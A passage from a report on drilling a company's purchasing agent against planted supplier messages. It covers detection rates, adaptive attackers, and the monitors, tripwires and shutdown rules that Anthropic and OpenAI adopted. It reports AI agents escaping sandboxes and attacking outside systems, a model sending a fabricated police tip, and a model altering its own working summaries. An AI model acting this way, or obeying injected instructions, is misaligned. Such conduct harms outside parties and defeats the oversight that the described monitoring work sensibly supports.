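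Only six messages got inside in these runs, too few to show how well the company detects them. The team therefore needs another test, in which it places the marked message directly in an internal agent's notes. Suppose it does this 60 times. Monitors or staff notice 30 of the messages within 4 hours, 36 within 15 hours and 45 within a week, while the other 15 remain undetected. The detection rate within a week is 75%, with a plausible range of about 63% to 84%.

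The median detection time is 4 hours if the team counts undetected messages as taking longer than a week. Averaging only the 45 detected messages would leave out the worst failures. In the earlier case of the false security review, about 15 hours passed between the supplier's claim and the installation. With that much time, the company would notice 60% of messages soon enough to prevent the installation, and the other 40% too late or never.

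Detection in real incidents has often been slower. The UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice its agents' behaviour in July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity eight days after its agents began compromising Hugging Face. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police.

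Finally, the team needs to run ordinary negotiations, with no marked message, to count false alarms. If 3 of 100 trigger an alarm, a company with 50 negotiations a week can expect one or two false alarms a week. That is manageable, though the true rate could be as high as 8%, or about four a week.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing with a fixed message shows only how well the safeguards handle that message, but a hostile supplier can change its message each time the purchasing agent refuses. The warning paragraph describes open requests to spread a message, so a drill that uses only open requests tests that paragraph under the easiest conditions. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, concluded from its agent-hijacking tests that evaluations must anticipate weaknesses nobody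 yet knows about.

The company can add an adaptive stage to the drill, in which a model rewrites the marked message over several rounds, using a description of the safeguards and the results of earlier runs. The model changes only the wording, and the message remains a request to remember and repeat a harmless fact. The company can also let the model change when the message arrives or split it across several replies.

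The team should then test the best version again in fresh runs, because luck may have inflated its first score. Suppose the model writes 50 versions that each truly get through 10% of the time, and the team tries each one ten times. At least one version will very probably get through three or more times by luck, so its success rate would look like 30% or more.

If the fixed message reaches the internal environment in 6 of 100 runs and the adapted one in 24 of 100 fresh runs, the company should use the higher figure to plan for hostile suppliers. Even that figure may be too low, since a real attacker could spend more time adapting the message than the drill allowed. A safeguard that does well against adapted messages deserves more trust. The warning paragraph has passed such a test, though only on one model.

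### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

After the summer's incidents, both companies announced long lists of measures. Some were already in use, others were still in development, and only a few came with test results:

| Measure | Status when announced | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment | In use | No detection rate given |
| Anthropic: search of recent internal evaluations for escapes | Done | No escapes from its sandbox, but several misconfigurations that models had used |
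| Anthropic: repair of training tasks that reward cheating | Under way since before the incidents | Controlled experiment on the effect of such tasks |
| OpenAI: production harness and instructions | In use for customers | Preliminary test, with far fewer attacks on outside systems |
| OpenAI: second model that reviews risky tool calls | In use for customers | Preliminary test, with most dangerous actions flagged |
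| OpenAI: wider monitoring of models' written reasoning | Partly in use | Estimate that it would have given more than a day's warning |
| OpenAI: stricter network isolation | Partly in place | No results given |
| OpenAI: automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert | In development | None yet |

Anthropic's classifier stops a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's search of past transcripts is a useful check on the sandbox, but doesn't show how well the classifier works. Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity evaluations while it put the first measures in place, and resumed them once its partners had new rules. The partners must verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and have the model try to escape under close supervision.

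In an experiment on the cause of the behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models could cheat on, then placed it in simulated incidents where another model simulated every tool. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that such tasks can make a model more reckless, though Anthropic doesn't consider them the only cause of its incidents. In April, Anthropic had stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them.

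Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits. In a later assessment, it reported adding tests for such misbehaviour, including a deliberately broken security challenge with no permitted solution. The purchasing company could run a similar test by giving its agent a budget that no supplier can meet and checking whether the agent reports failure or exceeds its instructions.

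OpenAI lists its measures as changes made, but describes several of them as still being developed. One of its goals is to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the decision in June, when on-call staff let the evaluation continue. But the first 30 minutes start when the monitor flags the activity, so the goal doesn't limit how long the activity can go unnoticed. The company should start timing its drill when the message arrives.

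OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which serve the same purpose as canaries, and separate layers of network controls, so that one compromised service can't open a route to the internet the way the package service did.

On September 16, OpenAI followed with a framework for publicly reporting misconduct by its models. Any employee can flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, the kind outsiders most need to know about, have no fixed deadline. The Hugging Face attack would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

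The framework does make smaller cases more likely to become public. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI had known about its agents' activity on the German wiki but hadn't disclosed it because the company didn't consider it a security incident. OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, it found 27 instances of a model altering the summaries it would continue working from. In another, agents that were supposed to share only local files put them on a public website. The cases give the purchasing company realistic ideas for its drill, but OpenAI cautions that they don't show how often such behaviour occurs, so the company has no rates to compare its results with.

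### Official guidance

The five countries' agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. The Australian Signals Directorate repeated this advice in August after an incident involving an agent. Collecting quotes would probably qualify as low-risk, but signing contracts or installing software on every server would not. The agencies also want human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, and they favour a gradual rollout. The company could therefore limit the agent to collecting quotes until it has done well in several drills.

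Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped write that guidance, and the country's AI Security Institute has contributed tests, such as those on inherited sabotage. Anthropic credits the institute and its US counterpart with materially improving the security of Anthropic's systems. Their testing doesn't replace a drill, because neither institute has tested the purchasing company's memory files, forms or staff.

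On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, published the ten voluntary practices that include canaries. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, as US agencies now must. Their advice on access closely matches the arrangement above. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists minimal permissions, single-use infrastructure and a strict list of permitted network destinations, behind a gateway that the operator monitors. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work.

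The practices centre on "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. The agencies treat an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. If a purchasing agent installs software, that would therefore count as a control incident if the agent came up with the plan itself, but not if it was following an instruction planted by a supplier. The company needs a response plan for both cases, and it may not know in the first few hours which has happened.

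The TechRadar contributor from Mitiga criticises this exclusion and adds that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, machine and network but leaves out identities and access tokens. His company sells security services, but the point is reasonable. A bank or code repository that receives an agent's request has its own records of what the agent did there, and the agent usually can't edit them.

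NIST addressed identity separately on October 27. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes principles that give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. A company that wants short-lived credentials for its agents today may therefore have to build part of the system itself. Its drill should also test that expired and revoked credentials stop working.
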